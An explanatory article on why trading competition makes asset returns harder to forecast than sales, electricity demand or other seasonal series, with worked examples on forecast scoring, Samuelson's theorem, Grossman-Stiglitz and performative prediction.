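# Neural forecasting in finance: why competing traders make returns harder to predict than demand or seasonal series

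## What is being forecast, and how forecasts are scored

Neural forecasting uses neural networks to predict the future values of a series of numbers recorded over time. Retailers apply it to sales, grid operators to electricity demand, and investment firms to the prices of shares, currencies and other assets. Researchers often report that neural networks predict asset prices little or no better than simple methods do. The usual explanation is that people who find a pattern in a price trade on it until little of it remains, whereas nobody profits from removing a seasonal pattern such as the Christmas peak in toy sales.

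A supermarket's weekly sales give a forecaster very different material to work with than the daily closing price of one company's share.

| | Weekly supermarket sales | Daily share price |
|--|--|--|
| Level | Last week's sales are a good first guess at this week's | Yesterday's close is usually within a percent or two of today's, but a trader earns money only on the difference |
| Trend | A growing neighbourhood can lift sales for years | A slow drift, tiny beside the daily moves |
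| Season | Ice cream sells in July and chocolate in December, every year | Weak calendar effects at most |
| Holidays | Shoppers stock up before Easter each time, and its date is public decades ahead | Every trader has the same calendar |
| Promotions | The store sets its own price cuts and can tell the forecaster in advance | The nearest equivalent is a profit announcement: the date is public, the content is not |

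### Prices and returns

A return is the percentage change in a price over some period. Pesaran (2010), in *Predictability of Asset Returns and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, gives the two standard versions. If $P_t$ is the price at the end of day $t$, and we ignore dividends, the simple return is

$$R_t = \frac{P_t - P_{t-1}}{P_{t-1}}$$

and the log return is $r_t = \ln P_t - \ln P_{t-1}$. For small changes they are almost the same: a share that goes from 100 to 102 has a simple return of 2% and a log return of 1.98%. Someone who buys today and sells tomorrow receives the return, so the return is what a trader needs to predict.

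A price forecast can look accurate on a chart without predicting returns, because tomorrow's price is usually close to today's. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) tested a rule that copies today's price as the forecast for tomorrow. On the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, the copied prices had a correlation of 0.9973 with the actual prices and an average error of 0.817% over 966 trading days from September 2021 to July 2025. Copying the price amounts to predicting a return of zero every day, so the average error is the average size of the index's daily moves, which are what a trader wants to predict. Sitaula and Opitz also trained five linear models and 24 neural network designs on the same task. All of them had correlations of about 0.997 and larger average errors than the copying rule.

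Plotting such forecasts also makes them look more accurate than they are. The line of copied prices is the price line shifted one day to the right. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains that readers notice the small horizontal gap between the two lines, but the error is the vertical gap. If a share drops 5% on Tuesday, the forecast line drops 5% on Wednesday. The two falls almost coincide on the chart, although the forecast missed the fall completely.

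Forecasters split the quantity they want to predict into signal and noise. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, write this as $y = \mu + \varepsilon$, where $\mu$, the signal, is the best expectation a forecaster could form from the information available beforehand, and $\varepsilon$, the noise, is the rest. In supermarket sales, for example, the December rise is signal, and the drop when a burst pipe closes the shop is noise. The ratio $\mathrm{Var}(\mu)/\mathrm{Var}(y)$ is the largest share of the variation in $y$ that any model could predict from that information.

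Only a small share of the variance in returns is predictable. Pesaran found a correlation of −0.068 between one day's return on S&P 500 futures and the next day's from January 2000 to August 2009, which means that the previous day's return explained less than half a percent of the variance. The correlation was weaker, at −0.015, in the years before the financial crisis (to August 2007). Adding other predictors may raise the explained share, so half a percent is not an upper limit, but it gives the order of magnitude.

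### The forecasts under comparison

The no-change forecast, also called the naive or random-walk forecast, sets tomorrow's price equal to today's. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus pure noise. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that no method can beat the no-change forecast on such a series except by luck. They list both stock prices and wind speed among the series that come close to a random walk. Traders don't affect wind speed, so the difficulty of beating a no-change forecast does not by itself prove that trading has removed a series' predictable patterns.

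The seasonal naive forecast repeats the latest value from the same point in the cycle. For example, *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, uses last January's figure as the forecast for next January.

A linear baseline's forecast is a weighted sum of past values or other predictors. One common choice is ridge regression, which fits the weights to past data but penalises large ones, making the model less likely to fit chance patterns that won't last. In *Simple Portfolios that Deliver Consistent Decent Returns* (2026), the predictors are an asset's returns over three separate past periods.

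A neural forecaster passes its inputs through layers of simple nonlinear functions, so it can represent effects that a weighted sum cannot, such as a price fall that matters only when the market is already turbulent. Sitaula and Opitz's models included long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a sequence one step at a time. Each sequence covered five days of prices, economic indicators and trading indicators. Even a modest LSTM of this kind has thousands of adjustable weights, while the linear regressions have about ten.

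A time-series foundation model is a neural forecaster trained in advance on large collections of series from many fields. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes its zero-shot use, in which the model forecasts a new series from that series' history without re-estimating its parameters. TimesFM 3.0 and Chronos-2 are current examples, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests both alongside the no-change and seasonal naive forecasts.

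### Scores for forecast errors

A fair test is out-of-sample, meaning the researcher fits the model on earlier data and scores it on later data. A rolling-origin test moves the forecast's starting point forward through the later data, which yields many test periods instead of one.

For sales and similar series the usual score is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed because older measures can become infinite or undefined in ordinary situations. A percentage error, for instance, has no value in a week with zero sales. MASE divides the model's average error by that of a copying rule:

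$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{average of } |y_t - \hat{y}_t| \text{ over the test data}}{\text{average of } |y_t - y_{t-m}| \text{ over the training data}}$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast and $m$ is the length of the season, 52 for weekly sales with a yearly cycle. With $m = 1$, the seasonal naive forecast becomes the no-change forecast. If the seasonal naive forecast missed by an average of 50 crates a week in the training data and the model misses by an average of 40 in the test data, the MASE is 0.8. According to Yohou's *Forecast Accuracy*, a page of software documentation, this means the model is 20% better than the seasonal naive forecast. That reading is fair as long as the test period resembles the training period. If a market turns turbulent in between, the MASE of every forecast rises, including that of the no-change forecast, because the denominator still comes from the calmer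 years. Many comparisons therefore divide the model's MASE by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the same test data.

For returns, researchers more often use the out-of-sample R², the share of variation that a forecast explains relative to a benchmark forecast $b_t$:

$$R^2_{\text{oos}} = 1 - \frac{\sum (r_t - \hat{r}_t)^2}{\sum (r_t - b_t)^2}$$

Suppose a share returns 3%, −2%, 4% and −1% over four months, and a model predicts 0.5% every month. Two possible benchmarks for the model are a forecast of zero and the share's earlier average return, say 1%.

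| Actual return (%) | Squared error, model (0.5%) | Squared error, zero | Squared error, earlier average (1%) |
|--|--|--|--|
| 3 | 6.25 | 9 | 4 |
| −2 | 6.25 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 12.25 | 16 | 9 |
| −1 | 2.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum | 27 | 30 | 26 |

Against a benchmark of zero, the model's R² is 1 − 27/30, or 10%. Against the earlier average, it is 1 − 27/26, or about −4%. The model has no information about which months will be good, but it appears to have skill when the benchmark is zero. The historical average is often harder to beat for a broad index that tends to rise, while zero can be harder to beat for a single stock, whose past average can be a very poor guide. Computing R² on price levels, with the average price of the test period as the benchmark, is misleading because even a no-change forecast of the S&P 500 would score about 99%.

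An R² of 1% against a sensible benchmark is high for short-horizon returns. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) uses artificial return series with a true R² of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1%, which suggests the range that researchers treat as realistic.

The hit rate, or directional accuracy, is the share of forecasts that have the right sign. Hit rates sound more impressive than R² values, and Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, shows how the two fit together. Suppose a forecaster gets the sign right with probability $p$, whether the coming move is large or small. The expected return in the predicted direction is then $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ times the expected size of the move. R² measured against a zero forecast depends on the square of this:

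$$R^2_{\text{oos}} = \kappa\,(2p - 1)^2$$

The factor $\kappa$ depends on the distribution of returns, and Zhang estimates it at 0.55 for the S&P 500. A hit rate of 55% then corresponds to an R² of about 0.55%, and a hit rate of 60% to 2.2%. These values assume forecasts of ideal size. A model that gets the direction right 55% of the time but exaggerates the moves can easily have a negative R². The hit rate also needs its own benchmark, because always predicting a rise scores above 50% in a market that rises on more than half of all days.

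### Scores for trading

A fund that chooses among many stocks cares less about the exact return on each than about which will do better than the others. The information coefficient (IC) scores forecasts on this by taking the correlation, across stocks at one moment, between the forecasts and the returns that followed. Researchers usually average it over time. A common variant uses the ranks of the forecasts and returns instead of their values, so that a few extreme stocks do not dominate. ICs are small and easy to misread. In the tables of *Which Past Matters?* (2026), a test on stock returns over minutes and hours, an IC of 1.90% means a correlation of 0.019, not a gain of 1.90%. Squaring that correlation shows that the forecasts explain less than 0.04% of the variance in returns across stocks. Wan and colleagues derive that the IC cannot exceed the square root of the signal's share of the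 variance, so if that share is 1%, the IC is at most 0.10. Unlike R², the IC does not depend on the scale of the forecasts, so multiplying them all by twenty leaves it unchanged but sharply lowers R².

A correlation this small can still be worth money, because a trader can spread trades over hundreds of stocks and many days, and much of the noise cancels. The standard test is a long-short portfolio, which buys the stocks with the highest forecasts and sells short those with the lowest (selling borrowed shares to buy them back later, ideally for less). Its score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return, usually per year. A portfolio that earns 6 percentage points above the risk-free rate with a standard deviation of 12 points has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

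Most published Sharpe ratios for forecasting models come from backtests, which simulate how a rule would have done on past data. A backtest has to subtract transaction costs, which consist of fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the price movement that the trader's own order causes. Traders measure these costs in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, and a strategy that gains 5 basis points per trade and pays 6 loses money even if its IC is high. The advantage of hindsight is harder to correct for. Pesaran grants that one can certainly construct strategies with higher Sharpe ratios than the market's after the fact, but doubts that this would persuade anyone who believes the market is efficient, since nobody had to pick those strategies in real time. Published tests of neural forecasters also contain simpler scoring mistakes, such as measuring errors against smoothed prices.

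### Which financial numbers the claim covers

The question is whether competition among traders makes returns harder to forecast than demand or seasonal series, and whether neural networks lose more of their advantage as a result. It concerns tradable returns, the gains and losses on assets that people can freely buy and sell. Many other financial series have strong patterns. In Pesaran's S&P 500 data, the absolute return, a simple measure of volatility (the size of price movements, regardless of direction), has a correlation of 0.26 with its value one day earlier and 0.36 with its value two days earlier, and some correlation remains after 120 trading days. A return is its sign times its absolute value, so the sign must be the hard part to forecast. Wan and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested foundation models on 1,000 US stocks. The models produced almost flat forecasts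 of hourly returns, but this problem largely disappeared for trading volume in the same stocks. Traders cannot buy volume, but they can bet on volatility through options, contracts whose value depends partly on how much a price moves. Option prices already include other traders' volatility forecasts, however, and the profit on such a bet is itself a tradable return.

A market is efficient when prices reflect available information, so that no forecast earns a profit after costs and compensation for risk. Pesaran shows that efficiency makes returns unpredictable only if investors are also indifferent to risk. Otherwise they demand a premium for holding shares, and if that premium rises in recessions, a forecaster can use the business cycle to predict higher returns, which are compensation for the added risk. Trading costs can also leave some predictability in place. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis*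 (2000), a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, raises the possibility that what remains is too small or too unstable to cover the cost of trading. It also distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which prices reflect all available information, from a more realistic one, in which they reflect information only to the extent that collecting it is profitable. Under the realistic version, some signal must remain, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to look for it.

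## How trading removes a predictable pattern from a price

Wheat is usually cheapest around the harvest, and anyone can forecast that dip. A futures contract sets a price today for wheat to be delivered on a later date. The price of a September contract should not dip as the harvest approaches, because the traders who set it know when the harvest comes.

### Samuelson's theorem

In 1965 the economist Paul Samuelson turned this idea into a theorem. Samuelson, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, showed that the changes in such a price from one period to the next are uncorrelated, under a rather general model of how prices move. Delcey (2019), in *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, sets out the argument, which needs three assumptions:

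1. The spot price, meaning the price for immediate delivery, follows some probability law, and traders know that law.
2. On the delivery date the futures price equals the spot price. Otherwise anyone could buy the cheaper of the two and sell the dearer.
3. On every earlier date, competition sets the futures price at the expected spot price on the delivery date, given what traders know at the time.

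Write $F_t$ for today's futures price, $P_T$ for the spot price on the delivery date and $I_t$ for today's information. The third assumption is then $F_t = E[P_T \mid I_t]$, and tomorrow's futures price will be $F_{t+1} = E[P_T \mid I_{t+1}]$. Today's expectation of tomorrow's price is

$$E[F_{t+1} \mid I_t] = E\big[\,E[P_T \mid I_{t+1}]\,\big|\, I_t\big] = E[P_T \mid I_t] = F_t$$

The middle step is the law of iterated expectations, which holds as long as traders forget nothing overnight. Intuitively, if they expected to raise their estimate tomorrow, they would already have raised it today.

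Suppose wheat will sell for $6 a bushel in September after a drought and for $4 otherwise, and the chance of a drought is 50%. The September contract costs $5. Next week's weather report will either raise the chance of drought to 80% or lower it to 20%, with equal probability. The contract will then move to $5.60 or $4.40, which average $5. The price will move, but nobody can expect to profit from guessing the direction.

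A martingale is a series whose expected next value equals its current value. This is a weaker condition than a random walk because it restricts only the average change. The size of the changes can still follow a pattern, so the theorem is compatible with the persistent volatility that Pesaran found in the S&P 500. Samuelson also covered prices that rise by a constant average percentage, and in 1973 he extended the argument to shares, assuming that investors price a share at the expected value of its future dividends.

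The spot price can still be easy to forecast under these assumptions. The spot price of wheat could follow the same seasonal cycle every year, and the price of the September contract would still be a martingale because it would already include the cycle. So whether a series keeps its pattern depends less on how regular the underlying events are than on whether someone can buy today at a price that ignores them.

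The theorem is conditional, though, and depends most on the third assumption. Delcey quotes Samuelson's warning that it "does not prove that actual competitive markets work well." Samuelson also pointed out that random changes do not prove competition. If a monopolist sells at a fixed price to many independent customers, the quantity sold may well follow a random walk too.

### A worked example with competing traders

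Samuelson assumed that competition brings the price to its expected value. A simple model of traders' decisions shows how this happens and where it stops.

Suppose traders know that a share will rise by $s = 50$ basis points tomorrow, on average. $K$ of them can buy today. Trader $i$ orders $q_i$ million dollars' worth, and every million that anyone orders pushes today's price up by one basis point. All of them buy at the resulting price, pay $c = 10$ basis points in fees and spreads, and sell tomorrow after the rise without moving the price again. If their orders add up to $Q$, the rise still to come is $s - Q$, and trader $i$ earns

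$$\pi_i = q_i\,(s - c - Q)$$

One more million earns the trader $s - c - Q$ points, but it also makes the rest of the order one point more expensive, which costs $q_i$. The best response to the other traders' orders is therefore to stop where $s - c - Q = q_i$. Since all the traders face the same problem, $Q = Kq$, which gives $q = (s-c)/(K+1)$. The part of the rise that remains for tomorrow is

$$s - Q = c + \frac{s-c}{K+1}$$

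Suppose the known move is upward on half of all days and downward on the other half, and the traders sell short before the falls. Suppose also that the noise in daily returns is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 100 basis points. If a move of $m$ basis points remains, the forecasting score R² is then $m^2/(m^2 + 100^2)$.

| Traders | Order of each | Profit of each | Move left (basis points) | R² | Correct sign |
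|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | | | 50 | 20% | 69% |
| 1 | $20 million | $40,000 | 30 | 8.3% | 62% |
| 3 | $10 million | $10,000 | 20 | 3.8% | 58% |
| 9 | $4 million | $1,600 | 14 | 1.9% | 56% |
| 99 | $0.4 million | $16 | 10.4 | 1.1% | 54% |
| Limit | | | 10 | 1.0% | 54% |

A single trader already removes 20 of the 50 points and more than half of the R², because R² depends on the square of the move. The trader stops there because a $21 million order would earn 19 points per dollar instead of 20, lowering the total profit from $40,000 to $39,900. Nine traders could make the same joint profit by agreeing to order $20 million between them, but each would then gain by secretly ordering more. Because they compete instead, they order more in total, which cuts the remaining move from 30 points to 14.

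With nine traders, 36 points of the rise happen today and 14 tomorrow. Someone who could foresee the traders' orders could still forecast today's 36 points, so the trading has not destroyed any information. But a model that starts from today's closing price has only the other 14 points left to forecast.

Trading costs determine how much predictability remains. If $c$ were 1 basis point instead of 10, the limit would be a move of 1 basis point and an R² of 0.01%, so a tenfold fall in costs removes 99% of the remaining R². By the same reasoning, the assets that are cheapest to trade, such as major currencies and the shares of very large companies, should be the least predictable.

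These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but related models give similar results. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (Lee, 2025) derives the version without fees, in which $N$ traders leave $1/(N+1)$ of the original gain. *Anticipatory Portfolio Optimization* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) adds traders who dislike risk, and who therefore place smaller orders and leave more of the pattern in the price. If risk deterred each trader as strongly as the effect on the price does, nine traders in the example would leave about 17 points instead of 14. As the number of traders grows, each holds a smaller part of the risk, and the extra amount left because of risk goes to zero.

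### Why some signal has to remain

The traders in the example get their forecast for free, but real traders pay for data, computers and staff. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that when information costs money, prices cannot reflect all of it. If they did, nobody would pay for it. But if nobody paid, prices would reflect none of it, and that could not last either, because the first trader to buy some would profit.

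Their model has one safe asset and one risky asset. The risky asset's return is $u = \theta + \varepsilon$. Any trader can pay a fee $f$ to learn $\theta$, but $\varepsilon$ can't be learned. Traders who pay the fee buy when $\theta$ is high, which pushes up the price. The others try to infer $\theta$ from the price, but they can't do so exactly because the price also moves with random changes in the asset's supply, which they don't see. As more traders pay, the price reflects $\theta$ more closely and the advantage of paying shrinks. In equilibrium, just enough traders pay to leave the two groups equally well off.

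The share of the variance in $\theta$ that the price does not reveal is then

$$1 - \rho^2 = \frac{e^{2af} - 1}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the price and $\theta$, $a$ measures the traders' aversion to risk, and $n$ is the variance of $\theta$ divided by that of $\varepsilon$. Take $n = 1$, so that $\theta$ accounts for half of the variance in returns, and $af = 0.05$. The price then leaves about 10.5% of the variance in $\theta$ unrevealed. If the fee falls by half, the unrevealed share falls to about 5.1%.

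Noise in the supply does not appear in the formula because it has two opposing effects. For a given number of informed traders, more noise hides more of their information. But it also makes information more valuable, so more traders pay for it. Grossman and Stiglitz found that the two effects cancel exactly, and they called the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

In this model, the predictability that remains is a reward for traders who pay for information. A forecaster who trains a network on past prices, which cost almost nothing, is closer to the traders who pay no fee. The theory suggests looking for signal in information that is expensive to collect or process, and expecting that expense to use up most of the profits.

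A fee has a similar effect in the worked example. Lee lets traders decide whether to pay a fixed cost before they compete. If preparing for each trade costs $1,500, nine traders enter and earn $1,600 each before that cost. A tenth stays out because entering would cut everyone's earnings to about $1,320. The pattern stays at 14 points, 4 above trading costs. *Certified Alpha Capacity* (2026), which models traders competing through research effort, finds that some excess information can remain even without a fixed fee. When research is free, $N$ traders leave $1/N$ of it, and if research has a positive cost, some remains however many traders compete.

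### How long a pattern lasts

An equilibrium describes where the market settles once traders know about a pattern, but they first have to find it. In *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* (2002, journal version 2004), Timmermann and Granger argue that stable patterns are unlikely to last long, because forecasters constantly search for them and move prices by trading on what they find. Once many investors discover a pattern, it will "self-destruct". This also makes returns nonstationary, meaning the statistical rules behind the data change over time, so a model that fits ten years of returns may no longer describe the current market.

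Timmermann (2008), in *Elusive Return Predictability*, describes how a forecasting method may work well while few people know it. As its record grows longer, more investors trade on it. When it predicts a high return, they buy at once, so the price rises now instead of later, and the method eventually stops predicting anything. Timmermann calls this process "creative self-destruction" and concludes that forecasters can at best hope for local predictability, in short periods that come and go.

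How fast traders remove a pattern depends partly on how easy it is to detect. In the worked example, a daily gain of 50 points against noise of 100 reaches twice its standard error after 16 trading days, while a gain of 10 points takes 400. A large pattern therefore attracts traders quickly, but what remains of it can go unnoticed for years. Timmermann expects predictability to be weaker at shorter horizons because a trader can repeat a one-day strategy about 250 times a year, which makes even a small daily gain worth pursuing.

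Information also reaches the price faster when informed traders compete. In Albert Kyle's 1985 model, a single informed trader buys gradually to avoid revealing too much. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) gives the same information to several traders, who compete aggressively, and most of what they know reaches the price very quickly. As the time between trading rounds goes to zero, all of their information reaches the price immediately. A signal that two firms share may therefore last much less time than one that only one firm has.

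A forecaster cannot solve the problem just by retraining often. A method that adapts quickly can catch a short-lived pattern, but, as Timmermann notes, it also reacts to outliers and raises false alarms. A method slow enough to avoid those false alarms misses the pattern.

A shrinking pattern does not by itself confirm the theory. Lee proves that a growing number of traders and a shrinking opportunity can produce exactly the same path. In the worked example, 14 points remain whether nine traders compete over a 50-point move or one trader faces an 18-point move. Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence on traders' holdings, or a comparison such as returns before and after a pattern is published.

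### What survives

The premium that investors demand for bearing risk survives because nobody wants to trade it away. Lucas (1978), in *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy*, includes this premium through a more general version of the martingale property, which weights each outcome by how much investors value money when it occurs. A constant risk premium gives a forecaster no advantage over the historical average, but a changing one does. Suppose the premium is 0% a year half of the time and 10% the rest of the time, each for long stretches. With the same daily noise of 100 basis points, knowing which regime applies gives an R² of 0.04% for daily returns, 0.8% for monthly returns and about 9% for yearly returns.

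A risk premium is hard to tell from a profit opportunity. Malkiel (2003), in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics*, judges investors against a random selection of stocks with comparable risk, which requires deciding which risks are comparable. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, pointed out that testing whether prices "fully reflect" available information requires a model of how prices form. Timmermann's rule of thumb is that if a method works over a long period, either investors overlooked it, which is unlikely, or its forecasts reflect a risk premium.

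Patterns smaller than the cost of trading also persist. If the known move in the worked example were 8 basis points and trading cost 10, nobody would trade on it, and the full 8 points would remain, with an R² of 0.6%. A researcher with enough data could confirm the pattern but couldn't profit from it. Some patterns in recorded prices don't reflect a change in value. Trades alternate between the lower price at which dealers buy and the higher price at which they sell, so recorded prices show small reversals that an ordinary trader, who pays that gap, can't exploit.

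In other cases traders see a profitable pattern but cannot act on it, because of obstacles that economists call limits to arbitrage. Miller (1979), in *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory*, objects that the standard argument relies on short selling being possible. Suppose the nine traders can buy before a rise but cannot sell short before a fall, and the share's owners ignore the signal. The traders' buying reduces the rises to 14 points, but the falls stay at 50. R² is then about 9% instead of 2%.

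In 1997, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described a different obstacle, which is that most arbitrageurs trade with other people's money. A fund might buy a share for $80 because it is worth $100, only for the price to fall to $70. The share is now a better buy, but the fund has lost an eighth of its investment, and its clients see only the loss. They withdraw their money, so the fund has to sell at $70, which pushes the price down further. A fund manager who foresees this will take a smaller position from the start. This implies that arbitrageurs have the least money to correct prices when the errors are largest.

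Private information helps predict a price until its owner has finished trading on it, but only the owner can use it. Forecasts made from public data will look poor even while the owner is forecasting the same price well.

New patterns also keep appearing. Timmermann lists changes in government policy, large economic shocks, new financial instruments and new kinds of investors among the causes. For instance, oil prices helped to predict share returns around the oil shock of 1973–74. Investors could hardly have found this connection earlier, because oil prices had moved less freely before then. The connection later disappeared. A pattern may return if similar conditions do, but investors who remember it will probably trade it away faster.

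The equilibrium in the worked example requires each trader to anticipate the others, and traders who fail to do so can create new patterns themselves. If nine traders each ordered the $20 million that suits a lone trader, they would push the price up by 180 points to profit from a rise of 50, and the price would then have to fall by 130. Noguer i Alonso studies traders who repeatedly adjust their positions at the same time, each responding to the others' last move. With up to three traders, the positions always settle. With more, they settle only if the effect of orders on the price is small enough relative to the traders' caution about risk. Other traders could use the reversals after such an overshoot as a new signal, and later simulations of markets full of AI traders examine this kind of interaction.

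### Adaptive markets and prices that stay wrong

Andrew Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis, from 2004, treats these processes as a kind of evolution. Investors learn by trial and error, profitable strategies spread, and losing ones die out along with the firms that use them. In this view, the degree of market efficiency depends on how many traders compete for an opportunity, and it can fall as well as rise. If a crisis drives eight of the nine traders in the worked example out of business, the remaining move grows from 14 points back to 30. Timmermann regards the life cycle of forecasting methods as consistent with Lo's view, but adds that this cycle could occur even if investors were fully rational.

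Lo's hypothesis fits Pesaran's observation that returns tend to become more predictable in crises, but so do other explanations. In a crisis, risk premiums rise, trading becomes more expensive, and clients withdraw money from funds in the way Shleifer and Vishny described. Lo's hypothesis can fit almost any history of predictability, so it is useful as a description but hard to refute.

A more basic objection, from behavioural economists, is that people make systematic errors and that prices can stay far from any reasonable estimate of value for years. Pesaran argues that if individual errors are mostly unrelated, they cancel out in the market price, so a market of irrational people can still be efficient. But in times of euphoria or gloom, many investors make the same error at once. Pesaran therefore expects markets to be efficient most of the time, with interruptions by bubbles and crashes.

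A price can be wrong even when its changes are unpredictable. Charron's *Inefficient Debate* (2017) distinguishes technical efficiency, where investors cannot beat the market, from fundamental efficiency, where prices are good measures of value, and argues that participants in the debate wrongly assume that the first implies the second. Suppose a share is worth $100 and trades at $150. Every month there is a 1% chance that the bubble bursts and the price falls by a third, and otherwise the price rises by 0.34%. The expected change is almost zero, so even if everyone agreed that the share was overpriced by half, no forecast of next month's return would beat a forecast of zero. A short seller would wait more than eight years on average for the crash and lose money every month before it. As Pesaran notes, a trader who believes that prices are too high may therefore still expect them to rise.

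A bubble leaves a signal if the price slowly returns to the asset's value. If an asset worth $100 trades at $150 and the gap closes steadily over ten years, its return is lower by about 4% a year. An investor with patient clients could profit from that, but someone forecasting daily returns would have to detect an effect of 1.6 basis points a day against daily noise of 100 basis points.

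## Why demand and seasonal series keep their patterns

A toy retailer who predicts the December peak orders extra stock in the autumn, hires temporary staff and rents more warehouse space. None of this gives parents a reason to buy their presents in March instead, so the same peak appears in the next year's data. Rival retailers predict the peak too, and their competition may reduce the profit on each toy, but December sales stay high.

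If Samuelson's theorem holds for a retailer's shares, their price already reflects the sales that traders expect next Christmas, so a forecaster who can predict those sales quite well can still hardly predict the return on the shares.

### Three conditions for removal

People remove a predictable pattern by acting on it when three conditions hold:

1. The forecast concerns a traded price, or a gap between two prices, so that anyone who foresees a change can profit from the change itself.
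2. Anyone may act on the forecast. One trader acting alone would leave more of the pattern in place than several competing ones.
3. Acting on the forecast moves the quantity against it, as when buying before a rise lifts today's price.

| Series | Traded price? | Who can act on a forecast | Effect of their actions on the series |
|--|--|--|--|
| Share returns | Yes | Anyone with a brokerage account | Shrinks the predicted move |
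| Retail sales | No | Mainly the retailer and its suppliers | Extra stock lets sales reach the forecast |
| Electricity load (demand) | No | Grid operators, power companies, some large users | Mostly none, though some users shift their demand |
| Web traffic | No | Mainly the site's operator | Extra servers let the predicted visitors in |
| Weather | No | Anyone can prepare | None |

Weather meets one of the conditions because people can act on a forecast of rain, but carrying umbrellas doesn't change whether it rains. Electricity load is a less extreme case. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's grid, and state regulators require power suppliers to secure enough capacity for the forecast summer peak plus a reserve. According to CAISO's *2025 annual report on market issues and performance*, the forecast peak for a median year was 46,094 megawatts (MW).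 The actual peak, on August 21, was 44,506 MW, about 3% lower, and more than 68,400 MW of capacity was available then. Suppliers had acted on the forecast by arranging capacity, so households could use their air conditioners as usual.

### When forecasts change demand

The table is a simplification, because forecasts can influence demand. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it changes the distribution of the outcome it predicts. One of their examples is a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

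They also give a small model of such feedback. A coin's chance of landing heads depends on a visible sign $X$, which is either +1 or −1, and on the published forecast:

$$\text{forecast} = \tfrac12 + \theta X, \qquad \text{actual chance} = \tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$$

The number $\varepsilon$ measures the feedback. The forecast is partly self-fulfilling when $\varepsilon$ is positive and partly self-defeating when it is negative. Ordinary machine learning assumes it is zero, so that the forecast has no effect on the outcome. A forecaster who retrains on the outcomes of the last forecast sets the new $\theta$ to $\mu + \varepsilon\theta$, and repeated retraining settles at $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$. Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable, because retraining there changes nothing.

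If $\mu = 0.2$, the +1 sign means a 70% chance of heads without feedback. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the forecast and the actual chance both settle at 75%, and with $\varepsilon = -0.2$, they settle at about 67%. Mildly self-defeating feedback therefore weakens a pattern without removing it. Trading removes much more of the pattern because the feedback strengthens as more traders and money arrive, which continues as long as a profit remains.

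Feedback can also be so abrupt that no forecast is right. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above one half and 1 whenever it is below. Retraining then keeps alternating between forecasts of 1 and 0, and the best available forecast is one half, which is wrong by one half every time. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) applies the same structure to Covid-19. If a forecast of high infections triggers measures that prevent them, and a forecast of low infections triggers nothing, both forecasts turn out wrong. The paper's solution is to forecast the outcome separately for each action. A forecast of high infections without measures and low infections with them remains correct after it is published.

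Retailers can use this solution too, since they choose their own prices, promotions and stock. A shop that expects a weak February may cut prices, which raises February's sales. The original forecast is then too low, but a forecast that accounts for the price cut can still be accurate. To make a similar adjustment, a trader would need to know what thousands of other traders are about to order, and they have good reasons to keep that secret.

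Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, recount how Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Three scholars later replied that a forecast can in principle equal the outcome it causes, provided that outcomes respond continuously to forecasts. The coin with $\varepsilon = -0.2$ responds continuously, but in the Covid example the outcome jumps when the forecast reaches one half. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible however predictions influence the data, if accuracy is judged over many predictions together, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable.

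Stockouts can make a forecast accurate but undesirable. Suppose customers want either 80 or 120 units of a product each week, with equal probability. The shop stocks exactly what it forecasts, and it forecasts the average of its recorded sales. If it starts with 100 units, it records sales of 80 in some weeks and 100 in the others, when it sells out. The average is 90, so it orders 90. It then records 80 or 90 and orders 85, and the orders keep falling towards 80. At 80, the shop sells out every week and its forecast matches recorded sales exactly, although customers still want 100 units on average. Real shops hold spare stock partly to avoid this.

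The seasonal pattern remains even in this case. If December demand is three times as high, at 240 or 360 units, the same process leads to December orders of 240, which is still three times the ordinary level.

A successful response to a forecast can also make the record misleading. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) describes a shop that restocks early because its model predicts a shortage. Recorded sales stay flat, and a later analyst cannot tell whether demand was stable or the restocking absorbed a surge. Electricity load data have the same problem when a grid operator uses a load forecast to set prices or shift consumption. The paper recommends storing each forecast, and the action it led to, next to the sales figures. It sets out a research agenda and does not measure how large these effects are, so it supports being careful with demand data but does not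 show that demand patterns are disappearing.

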